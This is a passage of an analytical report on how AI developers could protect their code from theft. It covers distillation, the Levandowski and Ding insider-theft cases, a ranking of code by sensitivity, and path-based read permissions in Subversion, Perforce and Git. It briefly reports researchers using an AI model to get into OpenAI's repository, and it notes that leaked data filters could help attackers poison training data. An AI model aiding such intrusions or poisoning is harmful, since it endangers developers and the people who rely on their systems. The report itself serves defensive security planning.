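Rivals also catch up by their own efforts. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute. Epoch AI considers this less surprising if methods become several times more efficient each year, especially if DeepSeek also learned from the outputs of other companies' models. A method that doubles efficiency gives a head start of about a few months, so if one leaked, its developer could lose much of its lead over a competitor this close.

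Researchers who change employers take their understanding of what works with them, even if they take no files. They can remember a scaling rule or the reason a run failed, but not a data filter of several thousand lines or a large collection of graded tasks. A copy of the code therefore adds much more to what a departing employee knows when the material is long and detailed than when it is short. Limits on read access also reduce the number of employees who learn secrets short enough to remember.

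A company can distill a stronger model without seeing its code by collecting the model's answers, often through an ordinary customer account, and training its own model on them. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed only 3% of its training compute. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, a White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 found that foreign organizations, mainly in China, were running deliberate, "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models.

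Developers still have reason to keep their code secret even though rivals can distill their models. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so it cannot copy one that a company keeps internal. Epoch AI also points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce but does not enable the same compute to go beyond them. A rival that wants to take the lead needs better methods, either its own or someone else's. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies, but that several other factors matter at least as much, including genuine innovation by Chinese engineers. Toner also named insiders and computer intrusions as other routes to American secrets.

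All these routes lower *L*, because the harm from a theft is the difference between what a rival achieves with the code and what it would have achieved without it. They lower it most for methods that are already public or will be soon, and for skills that a released model displays in its answers. They lower it much less for unreleased methods, data filters and records of failed experiments.

### Exposures of AI developers' code and designs

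In September 2026, Deutscher reported in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* that outside security researchers had used Anthropic's model to get into OpenAI's code on GitHub. Because the intruders were researchers, the incident is not evidence that a competitor gained anything. The possible harm also depends on what the repository held, since a company may use GitHub for public examples as well as confidential programs.

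The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes an earlier breach, in 2023, in which intruders got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. Restricting access to the code repository would not have protected those details, because employees had written them down elsewhere.

Neither incident shows how much a leak helps a rival. Measuring that would require comparing the rival's later models with the ones it would have built without the code, and a rival that used stolen methods would have good reason to hide it.

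A public leak could spoil the test OpenAI uses to measure its models' loss, which relies on a sample of its own code that it kept out of training. If that sample spread across the internet and into the training data of later models, those models would predict it too well, and OpenAI would have to replace the test.

### Ranking the code by sensitivity

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. The evidence above supports the following order, from most to least sensitive. Within each category, methods for the next model should rank above those in models already on sale, because rivals have not been able to study or distill the unreleased model.

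1. Data mixtures and filters. They produced the largest gains in Patel and Han's experiments, work on text that a rival can collect for itself, and date slowly. Attackers could also use them to plan how to get harmful text into training.
2. Training recipes, hyperparameters and the records of past runs. A few lines can summarize experiments that cost a great deal, and a competitor with enough compute can use them immediately. They rank slightly lower because settings change with each model.
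3. Reinforcement-learning environments. Companies spend heavily on them, and a copy is ready to use. Distillation gives rivals another way to acquire some of the same skills, however, and environments lose value as models master the tasks.
4. Unpublished model architecture. Most individual changes save less than a factor of two, and public designs are good. A change whose benefit grows with scale would belong near the top of the list.
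5. Cluster software. It helps make the largest runs possible and stays useful for years, but only a few organizations have clusters large enough to need it, and they would have to adapt it to their own equipment.
6. Chip-level kernels. They save compute only on particular chips, and strong public alternatives exist, such as FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in Transformer models.
7. Product code. Customers can already see much of what it does, and the company can replace any passwords it contains.

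The order of the first two is uncertain. If careful filtering matters less for the largest models, as Patel and Han suspect, training recipes should come first.

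## What insiders with broad access took: the Levandowski and Ding cases

US courts have convicted two former Google engineers of stealing the company's trade secrets. Anthony Levandowski copied files about self-driving cars in 2015, and Linwei Ding copied files about AI supercomputers in 2022 and 2023. Both men took confidential material that they could open with their own accounts, which supports the claim that insiders take what they can read. It is harder to tell whether narrower access would have limited the loss, but the court records are detailed enough to attempt an answer.

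### The server that Levandowski copied

Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and helped found Project Chauffeur, its self-driving car program, which became the separate company Waymo in December 2016. By 2015 he led the program's work on lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses to map a car's surroundings. He was also planning his own company. He resigned without notice in January 2016, and Uber bought his company that August for about $680 million.

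The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019) describes two places where Project Chauffeur kept its files. Circuit-board drawings and schematics were on a separate Subversion server, which staff called SVN. Employees had to email its administrator for a username and password. Presentations, spreadsheets and other documents were in Google Drive, behind an ordinary employee login.

SVN was thus a segmented repository for hardware designs, outside the main monorepo. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017), Waymo checked all traffic to and from the server against a list of authorized users, which it audited regularly. The best-known set of files Levandowski took therefore came from a server that Google had already closed to most of its engineers. Departing engineers also took files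 from Apple's car project, which was closed to most of Apple.

According to the court's order, Levandowski searched Google's internal website on December 3, 2015, for instructions on logging in to the server. On December 11 he installed the necessary software on his work laptop and downloaded more than 14,000 files totaling 9.7 gigabytes, about 2 gigabytes of which came from the lidar directories. On December 14 he attached a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours. On December 18 he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system.

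At the trial of Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, Uber's lawyers argued that Levandowski had taken the 14,000 files inadvertently because the server copied its whole contents to an employee's computer at each login, according to Courthouse News. A Waymo engineer had likewise told Waymo's lawyers that "we all do full checkouts". This may well explain why Levandowski downloaded everything, but it does not explain why he then moved the files to his personal laptop, as he later admitted in a plea agreement.

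### How valuable the files were

Google's staff disagreed about the files. The download did not alarm Sasha Zbrozek, the engineer who had designed the server and who described full checkouts. *Alarm didn't ring at Waymo before Uber was sued for theft* (Rosenblatt and Bergen, 2017) reports that Zbrozek told an outside lawyer in October 2016 the data was "low-value enough" for the company to have considered hosting it elsewhere.

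At the trial, Zbrozek partly backed away from his earlier opinion. He testified that the server held all the electronics for a self-driving car and clearly had a lot of value, but also that he did not know what a trade secret was. His earlier opinion is probably better evidence of how staff regarded the files, because he gave it before Waymo sued. Uber's lawyers said that a Waymo lawyer had told Zbrozek the day before the lawsuit that Google wanted him to describe everything on the server as confidential. But an engineer who works with a design every day can easily underestimate how much it would save a competitor.

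In the 2017 order, William Alsup, the judge in the civil case, found that some of the 121 trade secrets Waymo claimed were not trade secrets. He dismissed one, about the spacing of lasers behind a lens, as "Optics 101". But Uber's lidar matched Waymo's in some very specific choices about circuit boards and laser diodes, and Uber did not convincingly explain how it had arrived at them. Alsup concluded that some of the information had probably reached Uber's designs, even though Uber's searches had not found the files on its servers. He added that misuse might be almost impossible to trace, since Uber could attribute any breakthrough to Levandowski's talent.

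The dollar amounts don't clearly measure the harm. Uber settled before the jury reached a verdict, for shares worth about $245 million according to SiliconANGLE (2019). In the criminal case, Levandowski agreed that up to $1.5 million was a reasonable estimate of the loss. The settlement was more than 160 times larger, but it also ended a damaging trial for Uber, and the criminal estimate came from a plea bargain.

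A company that restricts code by sensitivity needs someone to judge how sensitive each part is. If Google had relied on Zbrozek's judgment in 2016, it might have loosened access to this server.

### How Waymo found out, and what happened to Levandowski

The server's access controls did not expose the copying. Waymo became suspicious in the summer of 2016 because so many employees were leaving to join Levandowski. A Google security engineer examined their activity and found the download around October, ten months after it happened. In December a supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee drawings of an Uber circuit board that looked much like Waymo's own. Waymo sued in February 2017.

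The same investigation found that two other employees had exported eight documents from Google Drive before they left for Levandowski's company. One of them, who had exported five of the eight, swore that he did so for his job at Waymo and kept no copies. A log can record that someone exported a file but not why, so a few ordinary exports are much weaker evidence than 14,000 downloads and a wiped laptop.

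A grand jury charged Levandowski in August 2019 with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. His lawyer said he had downloaded the files as an authorized employee and never brought them to Uber or any other company, according to KQED's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged in Uber Self-Driving Theft Case*. In March 2020 he agreed to plead guilty to one count, which concerned a document he had taken from Google Drive, not from SVN. The US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty* identifies it as a weekly progress report for the last quarter of 2015. He admitted taking it to benefit himself and Uber, and opening it after he resigned.

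Alsup, who also heard the criminal case, called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. The US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* reports that Alsup also imposed a $95,000 fine and ordered Levandowski to pay Waymo $756,499.22. Prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts. Alsup let Levandowski delay his prison term until the Covid-19 pandemic eased, and Levandowski was still free when President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, as Malay Mail (2021) reported.

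### What narrower access would have left Levandowski

It is unclear whether Levandowski needed the server for his job. As head of the lidar team, he was responsible for many of the designs on it. But Zbrozek described him in 2016 as a high-level manager who made no direct technical contribution at that level, and was not surprised that he might look at the files once out of curiosity.

A company could turn these two views of the job into different rules. Of the 33 charges, 26 concern files from SVN, and the indictment gives each file's path. All 26 files were in a directory called `Laser`, which appears to hold the lidar material.

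| Who may read the server | What Levandowski could have copied | Charged SVN files he could have copied |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an account, as in 2015 | 9.7 GB | 26 |
| Each team, but only its own directories | About 2 GB | 26 |
| Only engineers currently working on the designs | Probably nothing | 0 |

Splitting the server by team would have cut the volume taken by almost four fifths, but it would not have protected any of the files that prosecutors based charges on. Subversion would have allowed such a split, but the split has the same weakness as in the first section's example of Chloe, whose job required access to the most valuable directories.

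A rule that admitted only working designers would probably have kept Levandowski out. But it would have barred the head of the lidar team from his own team's drawings, and he could have asked someone who reported to him to send them. The rule also would not have covered the other seven charged files, which were in Google Drive. These included calibration instructions and the progress report, which a team leader would normally read.

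### Ding's copies in Apple Notes

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centers. He developed software that made graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips many AI developers use for training, run efficiently. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) says he began uploading confidential material to a personal account on May 21, 2022. The next month, emails from the head of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, indicated that the company had offered him the post of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

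Ding copied the contents of documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded those to his own Google Cloud account. A Google security manager testified that this method got around the company's data-loss prevention system, which monitors files leaving its network. The pasted text no longer carried the information that identified it as Google's, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*.

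Limits on a code repository would not have stopped Ding by themselves. Most of the material in the indictment consists of design documents and specifications, so an access list like Piper's, which applied to files in the code repository, would probably have covered little of it. No permission system could have prevented him from copying text that it already allowed him to open. His method still supports read limits of some kind, because software that watches for outgoing files has to recognize them, and an insider can disguise a file in many ways. A read limit prevents the insider from opening the file in the first place.

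Google noticed Ding only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. He did not mention the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer. He did this after signing the statement.

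Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It searched his network history only after that, and found the uploads that had begun 19 months earlier. Entrance camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office.

In both cases, Google's logs contained the evidence for months before anyone looked for it. Levandowski prompted a search by hiring away his former colleagues, and Ding by promoting his company on a stage. An insider who took the same files and drew less attention might never have been caught, so the number of known thefts is a poor guide to *p*, the yearly probability that an insider takes confidential code.

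### The 105 documents

Prosecutors told the court that Ding transferred 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Some coverage of the trial gave the number as 14,000 files, apparently mistaking the page count for the file count. Prosecutors based the charges on 105 of the documents, which they sorted into seven categories of trade secrets.

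The prosecution and defense disagreed about who could open these documents. According to the indictment, Google restricted the secrets to a subset of employees whose duties related to the subject. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued in closing that over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) adds contractors to that figure. The indictment and the defense could both be partly right, since the defense said "many" and not all. But 160,000 people cannot all have had duties related to the design of AI chips. If the defense was right about even a few dozen of the documents, Google applied need-to-know to its chip secrets much less strictly than the indictment suggests.

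The defense also attacked Google's confidentiality labels. Some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, and Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that nobody seemed to know how the rating system worked. In opening statements, the defense mentioned a cartoon marked "Confidential", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). These were the defense's claims, and the jury still convicted Ding. But bad labels would be a serious problem for any company that based access permissions on them, because the system would restrict access to a cartoon and leave an unlabeled chip specification open.

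Experts disagreed about what a rival could have done with the documents. Prosecutors said their expert witnesses had shown that the documents would let Ding skip "huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years to build. Miller (2026) reported that Steve Novak, a chip engineer who testified for the defense, told the jury that some of the information would be valuable to competitors but that nobody could use it to copy Google's data-center technology. Eslinger (2026), in *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told*, instead summarized Novak's testimony as saying that the documents had minimal value to competitors. Miller (2025), in *Expert defends finding that Chinese national didn't steal trade secrets from Google*, reported that the government had tried before the trial to exclude another defense expert, Isaac Pflaum, who had also found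 the material insufficient to recreate Google's systems.

The two sides were partly answering different questions, because a set of documents can save a competitor years of design work and still be far from enough to build a supercomputer. For *L*, the harm from a theft, the saving matters more than whether the documents are complete. The defense's stronger argument was that the documents were like one piece of a puzzle and that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into infrastructure. That fits the ranking in the previous section, which places cluster software fairly low because few organizations could use it. A startup like Zhisuan could have done little with Google's designs by itself, though a large Chinese cloud company could have done much more.

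### From fourteen convictions to seven

On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Both sets of counts covered the same seven categories of documents, but the espionage counts also required proof that he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Jurors said afterwards that they based the verdict on the kind of information he took and how he acquired it (Miller, 2026, *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken*).

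Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June to order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. Chhabria postponed ruling on the seven espionage counts until August 20, when he acquitted Ding on all of them. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the evidence suggested only that, by late 2023, Ding wanted to make money from the Chinese government. He had uploaded the files months earlier. The seven theft convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

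On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. In the August ruling, Chhabria had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

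In October the US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, made up of five Chinese entities according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

After the acquittal, Ding is an example of an employee who stole to start a business, and the courts have not found that he worked for a foreign state. Someone working for an intelligence service might have chosen the documents more carefully and would have had no reason to advertise.

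### Which documents Ding's job required

The indictment says Google authorized Ding to read confidential information about its data centers' hardware, their software and the AI models they ran because he worked on the data centers' software platform. That is very broad access for an engineer whose described task was GPU software.

The seven categories of secrets give a rough idea of what narrower access would have excluded. Two concerned GPU systems and the software that coordinates them, which were central to Ding's job. Three concerned Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and the systems and software built around them. The other two concerned a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines, and the card's software. Google used the card to improve its GPU products, so Ding may well have needed some of that material.

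A strict need-to-know rule might therefore have kept the three TPU categories from Ding, and perhaps the two on the network card. This is better evidence for segmentation than Levandowski's case, where the charged files from SVN all belonged to the team he led. But the rule would have worked only if it covered design documents as well as code, and if Ding did not need the TPU designs to build software for a platform that used both kinds of chip. He might have needed them, because engineers trying to make one system efficient often learn from how colleagues solved the same problem on another.

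The seven categories differed in value, so excluding three of them would not have removed three sevenths of the harm. Ding's company, Zhisuan, planned to sell software for managing clusters, and the GPU documents he needed for his job at Google could have been among the most useful to it.

### Reasonable measures and broad internal access

Broad internal access puts in doubt only one of the three conditions for trade secret protection, that the owner took precautions. California law, which Alsup's order quotes and federal law closely follows, requires only efforts to keep the secret that are "reasonable under the circumstances". A company can therefore meet this condition even if it fails to prevent a theft. The law also sets no limit on how many employees may know a secret.

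Broad internal access can hurt a company's trade secret case because it suggests that the company did not treat the information as special and gives more people the chance to disclose it. The company can reply that everyone with access had a duty to keep the information confidential. Every Google employee, for example, signed an agreement to hold confidential information in strict confidence. Even if 160,000 people know a secret under such agreements, competitors may still not know it, and the law protects secrecy from competitors.

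Uber did not dispute Waymo's secrecy efforts when Alsup considered the injunction in 2017, but it did at trial. Its lawyer asked Zbrozek whether anyone had warned him against letting employees download the whole server. Zbrozek said he did not know whether anyone monitored the downloads, and remarked that nobody monitors when you get water from the fridge either. The case settled before the jury could decide whether Waymo's secrecy efforts were reasonable.

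The Ding jury heard the argument about 160,000 employees and convicted him of theft, which required finding that he took at least one trade secret in each category and therefore that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect it. Besides the employment agreements, the indictment lists guards, badge readers, two-factor login, monitoring of file transfers and staff training among Google's measures. *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*, a commentary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, treats Google's steps as the kind of basic, good-faith measures the law expects.

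The verdict suggests that an AI developer can let most engineers read most of its code without losing legal protection, as long as it takes other precautions. This is only one verdict, it is under appeal, and juries do not explain how they weigh each precaution. Still, it weakens the previous section's legal argument for segmentation. Segmentation would still help in court, because a company with a short list of authorized readers leaves a defendant much less to argue about than Google left Ding's lawyers.

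Courts also apply the legal test after someone has taken the secret, when they decide whether the owner's precautions were enough to merit legal protection. Google passed that test in Ding's case even though its monitoring had missed nearly a year of uploads, so passing it is weak evidence that a company's code is safe.

### Suits by AI developers against departing engineers

AI developers have begun to make similar claims about their own methods and code. In August 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in federal court in California. It alleged that Li, who had worked on training Grok, accepted a job at OpenAI, then copied confidential files from a work laptop to his own storage and tried to hide it. A judge soon issued a temporary order restricting Li's work. Such an order protects the company while a case proceeds and does not establish that the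 allegations are true.

The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees to obtain xAI's secrets. xAI also alleged that another early engineer had used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-transfer feature, to send its source code to a personal device. OpenAI denied the claims. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to revise the complaint and did not rule on what the engineers had taken.

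Even if xAI's allegations are true, they do not show that segmentation would have helped. An engineer who trains a model needs to read much of its training code, so he might have had access to the same files under a need-to-know rule. The case for read limits would need evidence that an engineer took code unrelated to his own work. A company suing for trade secret theft does not have to prove this, and it may prefer not to raise the question because the answer could reveal how widely it had shared its secrets.

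## Enforcing read permissions on part of a codebase

The server that Levandowski copied ran Subversion, which can check permissions path by path, so Google could have limited each team to its own directories. Most software companies now use Git, which can't check permissions this way. Whether a company can enforce a read limit therefore depends on its version-control system and on where in the codebase it sets the limit.

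### Path rules in Subversion

Subversion keeps the history on a central server. When an engineer's computer requests a file, the server checks the file's path against a list of rules before sending anything. An administrator writes the rules in a text file. Each heading in brackets gives a path, and the lines below it give users' permissions: `r` to read, `rw` to read and write, or a blank for no access. An asterisk stands for all users.

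In the first section's example, Ben and Chloe both worked on `trainer`, but only Chloe needed `recipes`. These rules close the two directories to everyone else and leave the rest of the repository readable:

```
[/]
* = r

[/trainer]
* =
ben = rw
chloe = rw

[/recipes]
* =
chloe = rw
```

Suppose Ben and Chloe both request `/recipes/run7.cfg`. The server looks for a rule on the file itself, finds none, and moves up to the rule for `/recipes`. Ben matches only the asterisk entry, so the server refuses his request. Chloe also matches the entry for her name, and Subversion combines the permissions from all matching entries, so she can read and change the file. If they request `/website/index.html`, the closest rule is the one for the whole repository, and both can read the file.

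Small mistakes in this file can open a directory. If the administrator left out the line `* =` under `/recipes`, Ben would inherit read access from the top of the repository. The Subversion manual also warns that a user can't have less access than a group they belong to. If an administrator gave all engineers access to a directory and then denied Ben by name under the same heading, Ben could still read it. Version 1.7 began treating paths as case-sensitive, so a rule for `/Recipes` that had protected `/recipes` could stop working after an upgrade.

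### Gaps in Subversion's history

Subversion's *authz policy*, a set of notes from an early version, describes what users see when they can't read part of a repository. Ben's working copy would lack `recipes`. If he later lost access to `trainer`, that directory could disappear from his working copy at the next update. Because rules apply to paths rather than revisions, closing a directory also closes the old versions stored at that path.

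The history has gaps too. If Chloe commits a change to `recipes` alone, Ben sees only that a revision with that number exists. If her commit also changes `trainer`, he sees the author, the date and the changed files in `trainer`, but not her message, so he may not learn why a file he works on has changed. The Subversion project recommends avoiding such mixed commits, but a company that does so can't change restricted and unrestricted code in a single atomic commit.

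If Chloe moves a file from `recipes` to `trainer`, Ben can read it from then on, but he can see its history only from the move onward. Commands that compare two versions can fail if the file was at a closed path at some point between them, even if Ben is allowed to read both versions. Path rules also make creating a branch slower. Subversion normally copies a whole tree in one quick step, but with path rules it may have to check every path in the tree first.

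The names of closed files and directories sometimes leak, because a directory listing can include entries that the user may not open. According to the notes, the contents never leak, but this depends on the server checking permissions everywhere it needs to. Even a system built around paths needs the check in about twenty places. The notes list 11 library functions that must receive the check and nine kinds of network request for which the server's developers have to add it themselves, besides the checks on edits.

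### Perforce's protections table

Perforce, the commercial system that Google used before Piper, also checks paths on the server, but the order of its rules matters. The following table gives Chloe access to `recipes` and denies it to Ben, assuming both belong to the group `engineers`:

```
write  group  engineers  *  //depot/...
list   group  engineers  *  -//depot/recipes/...
write  user   chloe      *  //depot/recipes/...
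```

Each line of the protections table gives an access level, a user or group, a network address (an asterisk means any) and a path. Three dots cover everything below a directory, and a minus sign excludes it. According to Perforce's *How protections are implemented*, the last matching line applies. In an example from Perforce's *Helix Core Server Administrator Guide*, the server therefore reads the table from the bottom up. When Ben requests a file in `recipes`, Chloe's line does not match him, so the exclusion applies. When Chloe requests one, her line matches, so the server never reaches the exclusion.

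If an administrator swapped those two lines, Chloe would lose access. If someone later added a line at the bottom giving all engineers read access to the whole depot, Ben could read `recipes` again. In a table without exclusions, the most permissive matching line applies regardless of order, so an administrator who adds the first exclusion has to check the order of every existing line.

Perforce gives finer control than Subversion's choice between reading and writing. A user needs at least the `read` level to fetch or print a file, according to Perforce's *Set protections with p4 protect*. The lower `list` level lets a user see a file's name but not its contents, as Perforce's *Managing Permissions* explains. The exclusion above removes `list`, so it hides the names as well. An administrator can also restrict a permission to certain network addresses, which would stop someone with a stolen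 password from reading the code at any other address.

Renames can also cause access problems in Perforce. The developer's blog earthli describes investigating a problem with a source file, first on the server and then in the graphical clients, before the command line showed "access denied". In its example, a user has permission to read a project's current directory but not its old one. The restriction works as intended, but an engineer who doesn't know about the closed directory may mistake the error for a damaged file.

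### Why Git has no path to check

Git stores each file's contents as an object called a blob, and each directory as an object called a tree, which lists the names and IDs of what the directory contains. A commit records the IDs of the top tree and the previous commit, along with a message. Git calculates every ID from the object's contents with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that is in practice unique.

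Here is a small repository with one secret directory, using invented and shortened IDs:

```
commit 7c1e
└── tree a90f            (top directory)
    ├── tree 51d8        website/
    │   ├── blob e4a7    index.html
    │   └── blob 2f9b    LICENSE
    └── tree c6f0        recipes/   (secret)
        ├── blob 88d3    run7.cfg
        └── blob 2f9b    LICENSE
```

If Chloe changes one setting in `run7.cfg`, the blob gets a new ID. This changes the contents of the `recipes` tree, which also gets a new ID, and so on up to the commit.

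This structure does not by itself prevent read limits. Ben could edit `index.html` and build a valid commit that refers to `recipes` as `c6f0` without having the contents of `recipes`. Enforcing the limits on the server is harder, because a Git client can request an object by its ID without giving a path. The server has no record that `88d3` belongs to a closed directory, so it would have to search the trees to find out.

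The two `LICENSE` files show why the search is difficult. Their contents are identical, so Git stores them as a single object, `2f9b`, which appears in both a public and a secret location. The server may send the object to Ben because he may read one of those locations, but to determine this, the server must check every place where the object appears, in every version that Ben may read.

An ordinary clone makes the check harder still, because it includes the history. Git's manual warns that the protocols for fetching and sending code are "not designed to prevent one side from stealing data" and advises users to keep private data in another repository. The hosting services GitHub and GitLab serve ordinary Git repositories, so they have the same limit. They can control who may clone a repository, but hiding one directory from people who may clone the rest would run into all these problems.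 For a company that uses Git, the third premise of the case for segmentation holds only for whole repositories.

### What Git's developers told AMD

When Coiner asked for read limits on directories in 2018, AMD was using Perforce, which already had them. He wanted to move to Git because Perforce created enormous amounts of data when engineers branched many files, but AMD's legal duties required any new system to have the same limits.

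Coiner also proposed a design in which an administrator would mark a tree as requiring a certain privilege. A user without that privilege would receive a placeholder, perhaps with a note of which permission was missing. The IDs of protected objects would have to stay secret, because the server would give an object to anyone who knew its ID.

Jeff King, a Git developer, told Coiner that the request was reasonable but that Git's design would probably create many leaks. Git saves space by storing one object as a list of differences from another, even when the two come from unrelated directories. The data it sends for a file the user may read could therefore reveal something about one they may not. King could imagine fixing that leak but expected others. Git had no single point at which to enforce the limit, and one missed case would make the protection useless.

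Other developers in the thread mostly agreed. Bjarmason wondered whether the server's response times might help someone guess a secret ID, though he thought the attack might be completely implausible. Derrick Stolee, who worked on VFS for Git, Microsoft's virtual file system for large repositories, said restricting read access to directories was not a goal of that project and would break several of its design decisions. Junio Hamano, Git's maintainer, agreed with King. King added that someone could write a version of Git that carefully controlled access to objects, but the existing version was not close to doing so.

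Duy Nguyen suggested encrypting the sensitive files and giving the keys only to people allowed to read them. Coiner liked this because it required no change to Git. Everyone would still see the file names and commit messages, though Coiner thought visible file names might be acceptable at AMD and worried more about the messages. The repository would also grow because Git cannot store encrypted versions efficiently as differences, and an employee who kept an old key could still decrypt any version that used it. King suggested leaving placeholders in the repository and keeping the real contents on a separate server with its own permissions, as an existing Git extension does for large files.

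ZheNing Hu raised the problem again in *What's the best way to implement directory permission control in git?* (2022). Bjarmason (2022) replied that Git had no way to restrict read access by directory. He knew of no fundamental reason why it never could, but much of Git's code relies on being able to get any object it needs, and securing the server would be harder than changing the client. Newren (2022) thought that even a finished implementation would not be worth maintaining.

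Google had already tried to give parts of one Git repository different permissions, but Shaffer (2022), a Google engineer, wrote that these attempts had "only found pain". Gerrit, the code-review server that Google develops, can limit who reads a branch, but working out which commits a user may see takes a lot of computing. Merging is also harder, because a user can't resolve a conflict in a directory they aren't allowed to read, and Git has no good way to show them the conflict.

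Nienhuys (2022), who managed Google's Gerrit team, corrected some details. Google's repositories had thousands of branches at most, not the 100,000 or more that Shaffer had mentioned. The team was not removing the feature, though it wished nobody had added it. Because each user can belong to a different set of groups, Gerrit cannot calculate in advance what everyone may see. This is stronger evidence than the predictions of 2018 because it comes from people who ran such a system, although it concerns branches rather than directories.

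### Arrangements that can work

A company that wants to close part of its code has four main options. They differ in what happens at the boundary:

| Arrangement | History | Merges | Files moved across the boundary | Code copied across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repository for each compartment | Separate | Each conflict stays in one repository | Older versions stay in the old repository | Becomes an independent copy |
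| Submodules | Separate, but the parent records which commit it uses | The parent can conflict only over which commit to use | Older versions stay in the old repository | Becomes an independent copy |
| Filtered views | One full history, with a partial version for each view | Synchronizing can add many merge commits | Appear in the view as new files | Stays in step if the view maps it, otherwise becomes an independent copy |
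| Path rules on the server | One history with gaps | Someone who can read both sides has to resolve conflicts across them | Visible history stops at the closed path | Follows the rules for its new path |

None of these prevents an authorized person from copying secret code into an open place. If Chloe pastes part of a recipe into `trainer`, everyone who can read `trainer` can read it.

### A repository for each compartment

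With separate repositories, the server checks once whether a person may read a repository, then sends all of it or none of it. This is the simplest of the four arrangements to secure, and the one Git's manual recommends.

Putting a sensitive project in its own repository from the start is much easier than splitting it out later. If a company moves `recipes` into a new repository, it also has to rewrite the old repository's history to remove the code, and it cannot delete the code from clones already on engineers' laptops.

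Separate repositories also need a way to use one another's code. Johannes Schindelin, another Git developer, told Coiner about a project that he and his colleagues had divided into more than 100 repositories. Each repository published compiled versions of its code to a central store, and the others took what they needed from there. This arrangement also lets people build against code they aren't allowed to read. Coiner replied that AMD's code was already divided in much the same way, but that its engineers combined the parts by hand, so they did it infrequently.

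Stefan Beller pointed out a drawback in the same discussion. Two new components may each work on their own but fail together. Git can search a single history for the commit that introduced a bug, but here the cause is a combination of changes from two histories. A company can estimate beforehand how often it would have this problem by counting past commits that changed files on both sides of the proposed boundary. If `trainer` and `recipes` nearly always changed together, separating them would create a lot of extra work.

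### Submodules

A submodule is a Git repository that appears as a directory inside another repository, the parent. Git's documentation lists access control as a use of submodules. The parent records the directory's path, the address of the submodule's repository and the ID of the commit to use, but not the submodule's files. An insider who can read the parent but not the submodule gets an empty directory.

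He still learns that the secret project exists, what its directory is called and where the company keeps it. He can also see each time a colleague updates the parent to a newer commit of the project, which gives a rough idea of how active it is. The commit's ID reveals very little. King suggested that a company worried about someone guessing an ID could add random text to the submodule's commit messages, but a neutral directory name would probably hide more.

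The Rust programming language project has used submodules for years and dislikes them. Beránek and Jung (2026) explain in *How Josh helps Rust manage code across multiple repositories* that a change affecting both the parent repository and a submodule takes three steps: engineers change the parent, change the submodule in its own repository, and then update the parent to use the new commit. Between steps, one of the two may not work. Contributors also often accidentally commit a change to the submodule's recorded version. Rust's code is public, so this is evidence about inconvenience, not security. A company with secret code would face the same steps, and some of its engineers would lack the access to complete all three.

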